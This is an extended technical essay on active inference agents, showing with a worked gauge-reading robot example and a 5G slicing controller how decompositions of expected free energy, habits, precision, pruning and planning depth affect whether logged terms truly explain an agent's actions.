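If this robot is now offered the 80% gauge, with the preferences for reading divided equally between the two faults, reading scores 2.110 under either definition. Waiting scores 1.897 with risk over outcomes, so the robot waits, but 2.408 with risk over states, so it reads. The uneven preferences are artificial, but they fit the sensor as Champion and colleagues require.

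Champion and colleagues write that minimising the upper bound will also minimise the expected free energy. That is not true of this choice, because the option with the lowest upper bound has the higher score under formula 2. They leave open whether the two definitions lead to different behaviour in practice.

The gap between the totals is the average divergence, over outcomes, between the agent's belief about the state after an observation and the belief its preferences would imply after the same observation. Da Costa and colleagues take this gap to be close to zero. Millidge and colleagues call the two forms mathematically equivalent, but their derivation replaces the belief implied by the preferences with the agent's own, which assumes that the gap is zero. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns against treating the two forms as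 automatically interchangeable. An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of risk a program computes before comparing its terms with another agent's.

Champion and colleagues interpret the entropy term in formula 4 as a preference for keeping options open, because it favours policies that could lead to many different states. With the perfect gauge and evenly divided preferences, this term is 0.693 nats whether the robot reads or waits, since neither action moves the fault. Reading's entire advantage of 0.288 nats therefore comes from the preferences over states and outcomes. In formula 1, the reason for reading is the robot's curiosity, but formula 4 has no separate term for information.

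### Can both reasons be right?

One reply is that the splits are complementary descriptions of a single quantity. Corva presents risk and ambiguity as a "second accounting" of the same G, and gives both splits because different communities read different ones. This is correct as arithmetic, provided that the preferences concern outcomes. A company can likewise break down the same profit by product or by country without contradicting itself.

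A company can say its profit came from one product without ruling out that it came from one country. But people usually take "the robot read in order to learn" to rule out that it read because of what it wanted to happen. The second split gives the very reason that the first seemed to rule out. If the program only adds and subtracts the three quantities, nothing in it settles which exclusive reading is right.

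The code might show what the program computes. If it stores risk and ambiguity as separate variables, the second split passes the computation test more directly. However, the variables show how someone organised the calculation. Another engineer could rewrite the program to store the pragmatic and epistemic values instead, and the robot would make the same choices, because only the total affects which score is lower.

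The change test is more informative. Removing the epistemic value makes the robot wait, as before, but removing the ambiguity has no effect, since it is zero for both options, and removing the risk leaves a tie. These results are compatible because each comes from removing a different term, and each remains true whichever terms the program displays. They support the conclusion that the robot would have waited if the score had included only expected surprise, but none of the tests can support the further claim that its real motive was curiosity.

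Some questions still suit one split better than the other. An engineer who wants to know whether the robot expected to learn anything should look at the epistemic value, which is zero for a random gauge. Risk would be misleading, because it is as low for a random gauge as for a perfect one. Ambiguity is better for finding out whether the robot expected a noisy reading.

### Differences between options

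Whichever split an engineer uses, the explanation still has to compare the action with an alternative. The risk of 1.609 for reading the perfect gauge is a reason to read it only when compared with the risk of 1.897 for waiting.

The size of a single term can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose the designer adds some outcomes for a later task and gives them half of the total preferred probability. This halves the preferred probability of every existing outcome, so expected surprise and risk rise by 0.693 nats for both reading and waiting. Reading is still 0.288 nats better than waiting, even though its risk, now 2.303 nats, makes it look much riskier than before.

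The choice of units has a similar effect when outcomes are continuous. If Corva's agent recorded its position in centimetres instead of metres, the ambiguity of each action would rise by 4.605 nats, the natural logarithm of 100, even though its sensor would be no worse. The difference in ambiguity between staying and moving would still be 0.80 nats. Taking differences between options removes these arbitrary amounts, and researchers in reinforcement learning build short explanations from such differences.

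Differences between actions show how large the disagreement over H is, though they don't remove it. To explain why the robot read the perfect gauge instead of waiting, an engineer can report that expected surprise counted against reading by 0.405 nats, the entropy of the predicted outcomes counted for it by 0.693 nats, and the noise was equal. Readers can work out either split from these three figures. When the entropy difference is close to zero, the two splits give nearly the same explanation. Here it is larger than reading's whole advantage over waiting, which is 0.288 nats, so an engineer who reports only one split is also choosing which reason people hear.

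## What decides the action besides expected free energy

So far the robot has taken the option with the lower expected free energy (G). Most active inference agents instead turn the scores into probabilities, combine them with other quantities and then pick an action, sometimes at random. VERSES, which sells active inference software, logs the parts of G for each decision, and its *Action data reference* says these values help explain what drove the agent's choice. They do, but the choice can also depend on something they leave out.

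### The policy-selection rule

In its fullest common form, the rule is

P(π) = σ(ln E(π) − F(π) − γG(π))

P(π) is the probability the agent assigns to policy π. The softmax function, σ, takes the exponential of each policy's total and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A policy whose total is one nat higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable.

E(π) is the habit term, the probability a policy has before the agent considers where it leads. In *Active inference and learning*, Friston and colleagues show that habits can emerge from repeated planning, so a habit may have begun for good reasons that no longer appear in the current values of G. The label "habit" can also mislead, because in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) the same term usually comes from a higher level of a hierarchical model and may be closer to an instruction.

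F(π) is the variational free energy of the policy. With exact inference, it is the surprise of the agent's observations so far, assuming the agent has been following that policy. G, by contrast, concerns the future.

The last factor, γ, is the precision, which sets how strongly G affects the probabilities. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) compares it to an inverse temperature in physics. At low precision, the agent's choices follow G only loosely. Some agents adjust their own precision. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which precision rises when the policies' scores differ more. According to the same paper, engineers usually set precision to 1, but the default is 16 in the *Agent class* of pymdp, a Python library for active inference.

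Papers also differ in which factors they include in the rule. Van Oostrum and colleagues leave out habit (E) and F for simplicity, as does *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026). *Unveiling the Aha! moment* uses G alone before the agent has taken in new evidence and adds F afterwards. Albarracin and colleagues, who argue that a generative model makes an agent explainable, include both E and F in their diagram of policy selection.

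### The robot's odds

For two policies, the rule becomes a sum of differences:

ln [P(read) / P(wait)] = ln [E(read) / E(wait)] + [F(wait) − F(read)] + γ[G(wait) − G(read)]

The robot has made no observations yet, so F is the same for both options and does not affect the choice. The table gives the contributions of habit and G in nats. A positive contribution makes the robot more likely to read the perfect gauge.

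| Habits (read, wait) | Precision | From habit | From G | Probability of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.288 | 0.571 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 0 | +1.151 | 0.760 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1 | −0.847 | +0.288 | 0.364 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 4 | −0.847 | +1.151 | 0.575 |

With equal habits, a higher precision makes the robot more likely to read, and at pymdp's default precision of 16 it reads with probability 0.990. Doubling the rewards can make waiting more likely than reading, but changing the precision alone cannot, because precision multiplies the whole of G.

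In the third row, the robot is more likely to wait, although reading still has the better G. An engineer who saw only the terms of G could not explain why the robot usually waits. The habit counts against reading by 0.847 nats, almost three times reading's advantage in G. Precision affects the ranking here, because G outweighs the habit when precision is above about 2.95.

The explanation can include the habit in the same units as the other terms. Compared with waiting, reading scored 0.847 nats lower on habit and 0.405 lower on pragmatic value, but 0.693 higher on expected information.

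Choosing by probability also changes the result of the change test. Removing the epistemic value now makes the robot less likely to read, rather than switching it from certainly reading to certainly waiting. With equal habits and a precision of 1, the probability of reading falls from 0.571 to 0.400. With the habit of waiting, it falls from 0.364 to 0.222, so the information affects the choice even though waiting is more likely with or without it.

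### Evidence about what the agent has been doing

F matters most to an agent that does not know its own past actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares such agents with "action-aware" ones. An action-aware agent considers only policies that share the actions it has already taken, so its past observations cannot favour one policy over another. An action-unaware agent must infer from its observations which policy it has been following.

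Suppose the robot is action-unaware, its only policies are to read the gauge twice or wait twice, and the gauge shows a blank one time in ten. After the first step, the robot sees a blank. Waiting always produces a blank, so F is zero for waiting and 2.303 for reading. The blank carries no information about the fault, and G for the second step still favours reading by 0.259 nats. With equal habits and a precision of 1, the robot would read with probability 0.564 based on G alone. Including F reduces this to 0.115. The robot will probably wait because it infers that it has been waiting, not because of its goals or curiosity.

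In the 2025 paper, F seems to have helped separate optimal policies from the rest. Ten agents of each kind learned to cross a three-by-three grid over 180 episodes, choosing among up to 256 policies, six of which were optimal. G did not clearly separate those six from the others, but the policy probabilities mostly did. The paper attributes this to F, which in that program also reflected how certain the agent was about where a policy would lead, so it could differ between policies even for action-aware agents. Some poorer policies had a favourable G but an unfavourable F. G had more influence on these policies, and they became more probable than optimal ones. The paper bases this explanation on a comparison of the recorded quantities and leaves a closer study of their opposing effects to later work.

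### A complexity cost and a policy prior

A formulation from 2026 puts two other costs beside G. Nuijten and colleagues derive it by adding terms that favour information-seeking to the agent's generative model and then minimising variational free energy. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, explains it for engineers. The rule is

P(π) = σ(−G(π) − C(π) − P₀(π))

P₀(π) is the negative logarithm of the policy's prior probability, so it has the same effect as the habit term. C(π), the complexity cost, measures how far the agent's predicted future under a policy diverges from the future its learned model predicts. De Vries describes it as an anchor to experience that discourages overly speculative plans.

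The robot's predictions come straight from its model, so its complexity penalty is zero. A planner that finds its predictions by approximate optimisation may predict better outcomes than its model supports. If it expects a repair to succeed with probability 0.8 and the model gives 0.5, the policy's penalty is 0.193 nats. An explanation limited to G would leave out this penalty, even if it made the agent reject the policy.

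The prior can also include what looks like a preference. In one of their test mazes, Nuijten and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.182 nats to visiting a cue by dividing the action's prior weight by 1.2. The same penalty would reduce the robot's probability of reading from 0.571 to 0.526. Because the penalty is in the prior, it appears in neither the pragmatic nor the epistemic value. It would have appeared in the pragmatic value if the designer had put it in the robot's preferences over outcomes.

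An agent's goals can lie partly outside the decomposition of expected free energy (G). *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) adds an "inductive prior" to G. This prior steers the agent towards preferred states, whereas the utility term inside G concerns preferred observations. If the inductive prior changes which action the agent chooses, an engineer looking only at the decomposition could conclude that the agent was exploring when it was heading for a goal.

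### From probabilities to an action

After computing its policy probabilities, the agent still has to choose an action. Van Oostrum and colleagues have the agent draw a policy at random according to these probabilities and take that policy's first action. De Vries allows either a random draw or the most probable next action, depending on the actuator. The simulations in *Sophisticated Inference* always use the most probable action. Under that rule, the robot with equal habits always reads, and the robot with habits of 0.3 and 0.7 at precision 1 always waits.

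Random draws limit what the split can explain. At a precision of 1 and with equal habits, one of two identical robots may read while the other waits, even though they have the same beliefs and the same G. The terms explain why both were somewhat more likely to read, but not why only one did, since only their random draws differed.

An agent may not choose the policy with the lowest G, even when that policy has a clear lead. *Active Inference Tutorial Scripts*, by Smith, Friston and Whyte, gives an example with five policies that have equal habits. One has a G of 9.51, and the others have about 12.5. At a precision of 1 and without past evidence, the best policy has a probability of 0.833, so the agent would choose one of the others about one time in six.

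Agents that look several steps ahead can also take an action that does not belong to their best policy. Suppose one policy starts with reading and has a probability of 0.4, while two others start with waiting and have 0.3 each. The best policy starts with reading, but the total probability of waiting is 0.6. Nuijten and colleagues' agents add up these probabilities and take the most probable action, so they would wait. The agents in *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which models how people read charts, usually take the first action of the highest-scoring policy, so they would read. To explain the wait, an engineer would need the terms of both policies that start with waiting, because the best policy's terms would only explain reading.

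### Plans that never get a score

Expected free energy can be broken into terms only for the policies the agent scored, and a person or some part of the program first chooses which policies to consider. The chart-reading models score a library of four-step policies that the researchers designed by hand, partly to save computation and partly because they assume that people have only a few routines for familiar charts. If a simulated reader never checks the axis twice, it may be because no policy in the library includes a second check.

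Other agents drop policies while they plan. Da Costa and colleagues describe an "Occam window", in which the agent stops evaluating a policy once its G becomes much higher than that of the best one, and gives it an arbitrarily low probability. The policy's partial score explains why the agent dropped it, but leaves out whatever the later steps would have added. *Sophisticated Inference* searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes, and in its simulations abandons any branch whose probability falls below 1/16. pymdp uses the same threshold by default for this type of search.

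The threshold's effect depends on precision. At a precision of 16, the robot's probability of waiting is 0.010, well below the threshold of 1/16. A search with these settings would never examine what could follow the wait, however good it was. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) warns that an agent that prunes its search may miss preferred observations deeper in the tree. If waiting would have led to an excellent later action, the robot would have rejected that sequence without evaluating it.

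Tree search also changes what the recorded numbers mean. The method by Maisto and colleagues estimates G by running repeated simulations through the tree, and the estimate becomes more reliable with more simulations. The method also multiplies G at each depth by a discount factor and stops going deeper once the accumulated discount falls below a set limit. With a factor of 0.9 per step and a limit of 0.1, it would stop at 22 steps.

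During this search, the term E favours branches that the program has seldom visited, which is almost the opposite of a habit. Maisto and colleagues point out that active inference researchers usually read E as habit, so the term fails the label test for anyone who relies on that name. E also affects which plans the program examines, so it can influence the action even if G alone determines the final comparison.

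*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes agents that learn a habit policy, here a rule for choosing single actions, and use it to guide a search. Habit then makes some actions more likely and also determines which alternatives the agent compares them with.

### What a complete log would record

To explain a particular action, an engineer would need a record of the whole decision:

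- the agent's beliefs and the version of its model and preferences at that moment;
- every policy the agent considered, along with the rules for pruning and the depth of the search;
- the terms of G for each scored policy, including any discounts and the definition of risk;
- the habit or policy prior, F, the complexity cost and any inductive prior;
- the precision, which may change from one decision to the next;
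- the final probabilities, the rule for choosing an action, the random seed and the action itself.

Existing software already holds much of this information. The program listing in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* has fields for the allowable policies, habit parameters, precision, actions and action probabilities. The current version of pymdp returns each policy's probability and negative expected free energy (−G), and takes a random key when it draws an action.

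Those two outputs are enough to detect a missing cause. If the engineer also knows the precision, they can take the log odds of two policies and subtract the part due to G. For the robot with a habit of waiting, this leaves −0.847 nats, so something besides G must have counted against reading. The engineer cannot tell from this remainder whether the cause was habit, past evidence or another prior. Nor can they use the calculation to detect policies that the program never scored. With the full log and the random key, they could rerun the decision with the habits set equal and see whether the robot still waits.

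## How planning depth moves value between information and reward

The robot's scores have so far covered only its first step, not the repair. When the robot plans both steps, its reason for reading the gauge depends on whether the plan takes into account what the gauge will show.

### Planning with and without future observations

An open-loop planner picks a fixed sequence of actions and predicts the results as if it won't update its beliefs along the way. One such plan for the robot is "read the gauge, then repair A". A closed-loop planner allows for later observations, so its plans have branches, such as "read the gauge, then repair whichever part it shows". According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), standard active inference schemes usually score open-loop sequences. Sophisticated inference is the closed-loop version, which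 finds the best next action for each belief the agent could come to hold.

Both kinds of agent can update their beliefs as they act, so the difference lies in how they plan. An open-loop robot that sees "A" on the gauge will plan again and repair part A, but it did not account for this replanning when it decided to read the gauge.

Closed-loop planning takes much more computation than open-loop planning. In the planning trees that Maisto and colleagues describe, every action leads to a separate branch for each observation that could follow. With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, there are 1,024 ten-step open-loop plans, but a tree of the same depth has more than a million paths.

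### Why a reward maximiser reads the gauge

Suppose the robot's objective has no epistemic term and includes only the log probability of outcomes under its preferences, which serves as reward here. If the robot waits, it has to guess which part to repair, so the machine works half the time and the repair is worth −1.450 nats on average. If it reads the perfect gauge first, it repairs the right part, and the repair is worth −0.598 nats.

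The difference, 0.852 nats, is the value of information, which is the reward an agent gains by being able to use what it observes. Wei takes the idea from the decision theorist Ronald Howard, who in 1966 defined it as the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved, for instance by a clairvoyant. The value of information is never negative for an agent that plans well, because the agent can always ignore an observation. The robot loses 0.405 nats by reading the gauge, since it gives up the slightly preferred blank. The value of information exceeds that loss by 0.447 nats, so a closed-loop reward maximiser reads the gauge.

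Epistemic value, by contrast, counts information whether or not the agent can use it. If both faults needed the same repair, the gauge would still provide 0.693 nats of information, but its value of information would be zero.

The same thing happens in the Tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent must choose between two doors with a tiger behind one of them. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) uses a version in which the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the other, and −1 for each time the agent listens. Listening indicates the safe door 85% of the time. An agent that chooses at once earns −45 on average, and one that listens once and then opens the indicated door earns −7.5. The paper's reward-only planner, which looked six steps ahead, listened 4.28 times on average and chose the safe door in 99.5%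 of episodes.

### The robot plans both steps

The table compares reading the perfect gauge with waiting, where a repair follows either action. Positive figures favour reading, and all figures are in nats.

| Planner | Pragmatic, step 1 | Epistemic, step 1 | Pragmatic, step 2 | Epistemic, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | −0.405 | +0.693 | 0 | 0 | +0.288 |
| Closed-loop | −0.405 | +0.693 | +0.852 | −0.693 | +0.447 |

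The open-loop robot expects the repair to succeed half the time whether or not it has read the gauge. The second step therefore adds the same value to both options, and the robot's reason for reading the gauge is the same as before.

The closed-loop robot expects a reading to make the repair succeed, which adds 0.852 to the pragmatic value. It expects to learn nothing from a repair that follows a reading. After waiting, the repair reveals the fault. If the robot repairs A and the machine works, the fault was in A, and if the machine stays broken, the fault was in B. Both plans therefore provide 0.693 nats of information, but at different times. Over the two steps, reading has 0.447 more pragmatic value than waiting and the same epistemic value.

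Removing the epistemic term from both steps makes the open-loop robot wait, but the closed-loop robot still reads. If a tester removes it only from the first step, a repair after a wait still counts as gaining information, so reading scores 0.246 nats worse than waiting and the closed-loop robot waits. A display that shows only the first step would also be misleading, since its figures are the same for both robots.

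Both robots read the gauge and then repair the right part, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. "It read the gauge to find out which part to repair" is a faithful explanation of the closed-loop robot, because its program scored the reading for the better repair it would allow. The same explanation is unfaithful for the open-loop robot, because its program scored the reading for the information it would provide and predicted no effect on the repair.

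Closed-loop planning also removes the disagreement between the two splits in this example. The entropy of the predicted outcomes, summed over both steps, is the same for reading and waiting, and ambiguity is zero throughout. Reading therefore has a 0.447-nat advantage in risk, equal to its advantage in pragmatic value.

With a less reliable gauge that is right 80% of the time, the open-loop robot waits and the closed-loop robot reads the gauge. For the open-loop robot, waiting beats reading by 0.213 nats. For the closed-loop robot, reading raises the chance of a successful repair from 0.5 to 0.8, which is worth 0.511 nats. After subtracting the penalty for losing the blank, reading beats waiting by 0.106 nats. The closed-loop robot reads any gauge that is right more than about 74% of the time, whereas the open-loop robot needs one that is right almost 92% of the time.

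### Four planners

Wei compares these kinds of planner by treating the agent's belief as its position in a decision problem. Each action earns a reward that depends on the current belief and moves the agent to a new one. An open-loop planner uses its prediction as the next belief, so the action completely determines it. For a closed-loop planner, the next belief also depends on the observation it receives. Either planner may or may not add information gain to the reward, which gives four combinations. The last column shows the advantage of reading the perfect gauge over waiting.

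| Planner | What it maximises | Allows for later observations | Lead of reading (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop reward planner | Reward | No | −0.405 |
| Standard expected free energy | Reward and information | No | +0.288 |
| Bayes-optimal planner | Reward | Yes | +0.447 |
| Sophisticated inference | Reward and information | Yes | +0.447 |

The Bayes-optimal planner has the highest expected reward possible for an agent with these beliefs. Wei argues that standard expected free energy approximates this planner because the information term makes up for observations that the open-loop plan ignores. For the robot, for example, the information term is 0.693 nats, close to the 0.852 nats of reward that the open-loop plan fails to count.

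Wei's main theorem puts a ceiling on how much reward each of the two open-loop agents loses compared with the Bayes-optimal planner:

Without the information term: loss ≤ a/(1 − d) + (k + 1)dRI/(1 − d)²

With the information term: loss ≤ a/(1 − d) + (k + 1)dRI/(1 − d)² − (k + 1)I/(1 − d)

Here d is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward, and I is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal planner. The quantity a measures how far below its own favourite actions the agent ranks that planner's actions, and k limits how much more often the agent ends up in any situation than that planner does. With d = 0.95 and R = 1, the information term lowers the middle part of the ceiling by about 5%.

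A lower ceiling does not guarantee a smaller loss, and the theorem needs strong assumptions. The preferences must be strong enough that, on average, an observation adds more pragmatic value than it removes in epistemic value. The value of a for the agent with the information term must be no larger than the other agent's. Every step must also provide at least two nats of information, which requires at least eight equally likely states. The repair robot never has more than 0.693 nats to gain, and any agent investigating a state that does not change will eventually run out of information to gain. Wei calls the assumptions about behaviour conservative, and notes that in many problems the value of information vanishes after a few steps, leaving little difference between the planners.

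Outside those assumptions, the information term can make an open-loop agent worse. If both faults need the same repair, the robot still gives up 0.405 nats to read a gauge it has no use for, while the open-loop reward planner correctly waits.

### Counting information twice

An agent using sophisticated inference plans how it will use future observations, so its pragmatic term already includes the value of information. Sophisticated inference then adds information gain as a separate term. Wei points out that, for this reason, it no longer approximates the Bayes-optimal planner. Its closed-loop reward calculation is exactly the Bayes-optimal one, and the added term can lead the agent to seek information instead of pursuing its task.

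With two parts, the extra information cancelled. Suppose instead that the fault is equally likely to be in any of three parts, and that the gauge has a third reading, which the robot prefers as much as the other two. The other preferences keep their proportions. If the robot waits, its repair succeeds one time in three, and a failed repair leaves two parts that could be faulty. Reading now exceeds waiting by 0.731 nats in pragmatic value and 0.462 nats in epistemic value. The epistemic advantage comes from knowing which of those two parts was faulty, which the robot can't use because it has no second repair.

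This bonus changes the choice if the designer makes a blank four times as preferable as a reading. Reading then loses 0.250 nats of pragmatic value, after counting its benefit to the repair, so the Bayes-optimal robot waits. The sophisticated robot reads, because the 0.462 nats of information outweigh the loss.

The distraction can continue even after the agent knows its world. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that the information term can make an agent lose reward at a constant rate, even if its designer gives it the exact probabilities and rewards. Suppose a button lights one of eight lamps at random, and the agent's model treats the lit lamp as part of the hidden state. Each press then provides 2.079 nats of information about that state. The agent will keep choosing the button over an action whose pragmatic value is one nat higher, no matter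 how many times it has pressed the button.

What counts as information here depends on how the designer set up the model. The repair robot's model treated the randomness in a gauge's readings as observation noise, so the gauge had no epistemic value. If the model had treated that randomness as a hidden state, the same gauge would have looked informative.

### The exchange rate between nats and reward

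Adding information to reward requires a rate of exchange, which the sharpness of the preferences supplies. Let the preferred probability of an outcome be proportional to exp(λr), where r is its reward and λ is the sharpness. For plans of equal length, Wei shows that minimising G then amounts to maximising

expected reward + (1/λ) × information gain

A nat of information is therefore worth 1/λ units of reward. The robot's original preferences correspond to λ = 1, and doubling its rewards has the same effect as setting λ to 2. The table shows how this affects the sophisticated robot's comparison of reading and waiting in the original three-part example.

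| Sharpness (λ) | Pragmatic lead of reading | Epistemic lead of reading | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.462 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.462 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.462 | 0.462 | 24% |

In every row, the robot reads the same gauge for the same possible benefits, and a reward maximiser would make the same choice. But "it read mostly for information" is true only in the first row. An engineer who reports the share of value that comes from information should also report the sharpness and how the designer chose it.

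Cooper and Velasquez argue that nobody has to choose the rate. They prove that, for problems in which looking does not alter the hidden state, sophisticated inference is the same as maximising reward plus information gain with a weight of 1. In their view, the theory fixes this weight because both parts of G are in nats. But they enter rewards directly instead of converting them into preferred probabilities, so the designer's unit of reward still sets the rate. In the Tiger problem, the first listen provides 0.270 nats, less than its penalty of 1. If someone divided all the rewards by ten, a reward maximiser would behave the same way, but the penalty for listening would fall to 0.1 and the information gain alone would outweigh it.

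Cooper and Velasquez's results also suggest that a weight of 1 doesn't suit every problem. In their main test problems, it earned close to the most reward, and any weight between 0.5 and 2 earned about the same. In a simple problem with mild penalties, a weight of 1 made the agent explore too much. They also searched for the best weight in each of 100 randomly generated two-state problems. A weight of 1 was close to the best in 9% of them when the agent looked one step ahead, and in 32% when it looked three steps ahead.

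Other researchers treat the rate as something to set or adjust. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which a sufficiently large "curiosity coefficient" guarantees both learning and limited losses, and warn that too large a coefficient causes needless exploration. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes this coefficient as an exchange rate between knowledge and goals, and changes it as the agent learns. If the rate varies, the epistemic share of a decision can change even when the available information stays the same.

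Kandemir and Çelikok show that when an agent is still learning its model, no fixed weight on novelty stays right for long. As the agent repeats an action, the novelty of another try falls in inverse proportion to the number of tries, but the likely error in its estimate of the action's value falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. After 100 times as many tries, novelty is 100 times smaller but the error is only about 10 times smaller. An agent with a fixed weight on novelty can therefore abandon the best action too early. Their corrected agent multiplies the square root of novelty by the range of rewards it could still receive, so its exploration term is no longer measured in nats.

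### When minimising G maximises reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) works out when an active inference agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward. The agent must know how its actions change the world, infer hidden states exactly, and have infinitely sharp preferences, which give all their probability to the most rewarding states. Under these conditions, the standard scheme is optimal for one-step plans but not in general for longer ones, while sophisticated inference is optimal for plans of any finite length.

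They trace the standard scheme's failure to how it adds up plans. It rates a first action by combining every sequence that begins with that action, including sequences whose later steps the agent would reject once it saw where it was. Sophisticated inference counts only the later actions that would be best in each situation, as does the classic method of planning backwards from the final step.

Sharper preferences lead the two-part robot to worse choices if it plans open-loop. It reads as long as the sharpness λ is below 1.71. Above that, the lost blank outweighs the information, so the robot waits, guesses which part to repair and is wrong half the time. With closed-loop planning, it reads at any sharpness.

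Infinite sharpness is a mathematical limit, but finite sharpness can be enough to prevent a particular distraction. The sophisticated robot that read the three-part gauge despite strongly preferring a blank would wait if the designer doubled its rewards, because by reading it would then lose 0.500 nats of pragmatic value and gain only 0.462 nats of information.

These results make it harder to call an action curious just because it gathered information or had a large epistemic term. A pure reward maximiser gathers information too, and with sharp enough preferences the epistemic term affects the choice only when options are nearly tied. A stricter test is whether the agent gave up reward that a closed-loop reward maximiser would have taken. By this test, the three-part robot with the strongly preferred blank was curious, since it gave up 0.250 nats, but the two-part closed-loop robot was not.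 The open-loop robot needed its information term to read, but it gave up nothing by reading, because the Bayes-optimal planner would have read too.

In the limit, an agent can still be curious when two plans earn exactly the same reward. Da Costa and colleagues write that the agent then picks the plan that keeps its options open and makes its observations as informative as possible. Their formula rewards uncertainty about future states and penalises ambiguity, which is not quite the same as rewarding information. Suppose the robot has no repairs left and likes a blank exactly as much as a reading. The fault's location is equally uncertain whether or not the robot reads the gauge, and neither a perfect gauge nor a blank is ambiguous, since each is fully predictable once the fault is known. The formula therefore scores the two plans equally, although only the gauge would give the robot information.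 If the agent's preferences concern outcomes instead of states, the epistemic value breaks the tie and the robot reads the gauge.

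## Evidence from working agents: displaying the terms and removing them

An engineer can work through the repair robot's scores by hand, but nobody can do that for a large agent. Some researchers therefore display the terms of expected free energy (G) while the agent runs, and others remove a term to see what changes.

### A controller that displays its terms

The controller in *BRAIN* divides radio capacity on a private 5G network. One cell serves two devices, which carry three kinds of traffic: video and similar traffic that needs a high data rate, control signals that need short delays, and occasional sensor reports that must arrive reliably. Network engineers call the share of a network that serves one kind of traffic a slice.

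Every few tens of milliseconds, the controller receives each slice's data rate, queue length and number of delivered data blocks, and infers from them whether demand on the slice is low, medium or high. It then decides how to divide the capacity and which scheduling method each slice should use. Its preferences favour a high rate for video, a short queue for control signals and steady delivery for sensor reports.

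In tests against a fixed scheduling rule and five deep reinforcement learning agents, the controller earned the most reward. After a surge in traffic, it also recovered fastest and kept all three slices within their targets most reliably. These results concern performance. *BRAIN* separately claims that the split of G "justifies each action" and makes "causal and auditable explanations" possible.

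At each step, the paper's algorithm logs the controller's beliefs, the total score of every candidate action and the chosen action. One set of charts shows the beliefs as heat maps, with arrows marking when the controller took a "Check" action to gather information. After a check at about step 60, for instance, the controller's belief about the control slice settles on medium demand. The paper's list of actions does not include a check, although the text mentions probing a slice by giving it more capacity.

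A second set of charts plots the epistemic and extrinsic terms of the chosen action over time. For video, the epistemic term is larger at first and then declines. For control signals, the two terms are more evenly balanced from the start, and for sensor reports, the epistemic term dominates the first half of the run. According to *BRAIN*, the controller explores until it is confident about demand, then pursues its goals.

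### What the charts leave out

The charts omit the terms for actions the controller rejected, so an operator cannot tell whether a large epistemic term favoured one action over another. The term may have been nearly equal for all the actions, because the controller receives performance reports at every interval whatever it does.

Corva distinguishes an objective whose information term can never differ between two actions from one whose information term can differ but happens to be equal in a particular comparison. A chart of only the chosen action's terms could look the same in both cases, and also when the information term decided the choice.

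The decline of the epistemic term is ambiguous for a similar reason. Once the controller has little uncertainty about demand, any action provides less new information, so the term would fall even if information gain had never affected a decision.

*BRAIN* describes the extrinsic curve inconsistently. It defines the extrinsic term as a cost, the divergence of predicted outcomes from preferred ones, but calls its rise an increase in "cost" for one slice and in "value" for another. It takes both rises as signs of goal-directed behaviour. If the curve plots a cost, a rise means that the controller predicts outcomes further from its targets, but an operator who read it as a value would conclude the opposite.

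Each slice also has its own chart, though every action divides a single pool of capacity among all three. The printed formulas give one score for the whole network and no rule for dividing that score among the slices. An operator who wants to know why video lost capacity would need to see what the other slices gained, on the same scale.

The algorithm already calculates both terms for every action before combining them. It would only have to store them so that a display could compare the chosen action with the best rejected one.

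### Four scoring rules under one name

The formulas in *BRAIN* are also inconsistent about what the controller minimises. As before, X is the expected surprise under the preferences, H is the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and N is the entropy that remains once the state is known. The standard score is X − H + N.

If the model in the paper's general definition includes the preferences, the definition gives what Millidge and colleagues call the free energy of the future. With exact inference it equals X, so information has no effect. A later formula for one-step plans adds the information gain to the expected surprise, which makes informative actions score worse, although the accompanying text says that information lowers G. The algorithm subtracts the information gain from the risk:

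(X − H) − (H − N) = X − 2H + N

This counts the entropy of the predicted outcomes twice, because the risk term already favors actions with varied outcomes and the information gain favors them again.

The table applies each rule to the repair robot. In the middle column, the designer has lowered the preferred probability of each gauge reading from 0.10 to 0.06 and added the difference to the preferred probability of a working machine. Waiting scores 1.897 under every rule, so the robot reads the gauge wherever the table shows a lower score.

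| Rule | Perfect gauge, readings preferred at 0.10 | Perfect gauge, readings preferred at 0.06 | Random gauge, readings preferred at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard G: X − H + N | 1.609 | 2.120 | 2.303 |
| General definition: X | 2.303 | 2.813 | 2.303 |
| One-step formula: X + H − N | 2.996 | 3.507 | 2.303 |
| Algorithm: X − 2H + N | 0.916 | 1.427 | 1.609 |

With readings preferred at 0.06, the standard score favours waiting, but the algorithm favours reading. The algorithm would even make the robot read a random gauge, which provides no information, because the gauge's readings vary.

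Displaying risk beside information gain can mislead an engineer even if the program computes G correctly. For the perfect gauge with readings preferred at 0.06, reading has 0.223 nats more risk than waiting and 0.693 nats more information gain. Both figures are correct, but an engineer who weighs them against each other will wrongly conclude that reading is better by 0.470 nats. Information gain has to be weighed against pragmatic value, which is 0.916 nats lower for reading, so waiting is better by 0.223 nats.

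If the controller ran the algorithm as printed, its charts could still accurately show the two terms it used. But an operator who believed the controller was minimising expected free energy would underestimate how strongly it favoured actions with varied outcomes. *BRAIN* does not make clear which formula produced its results.

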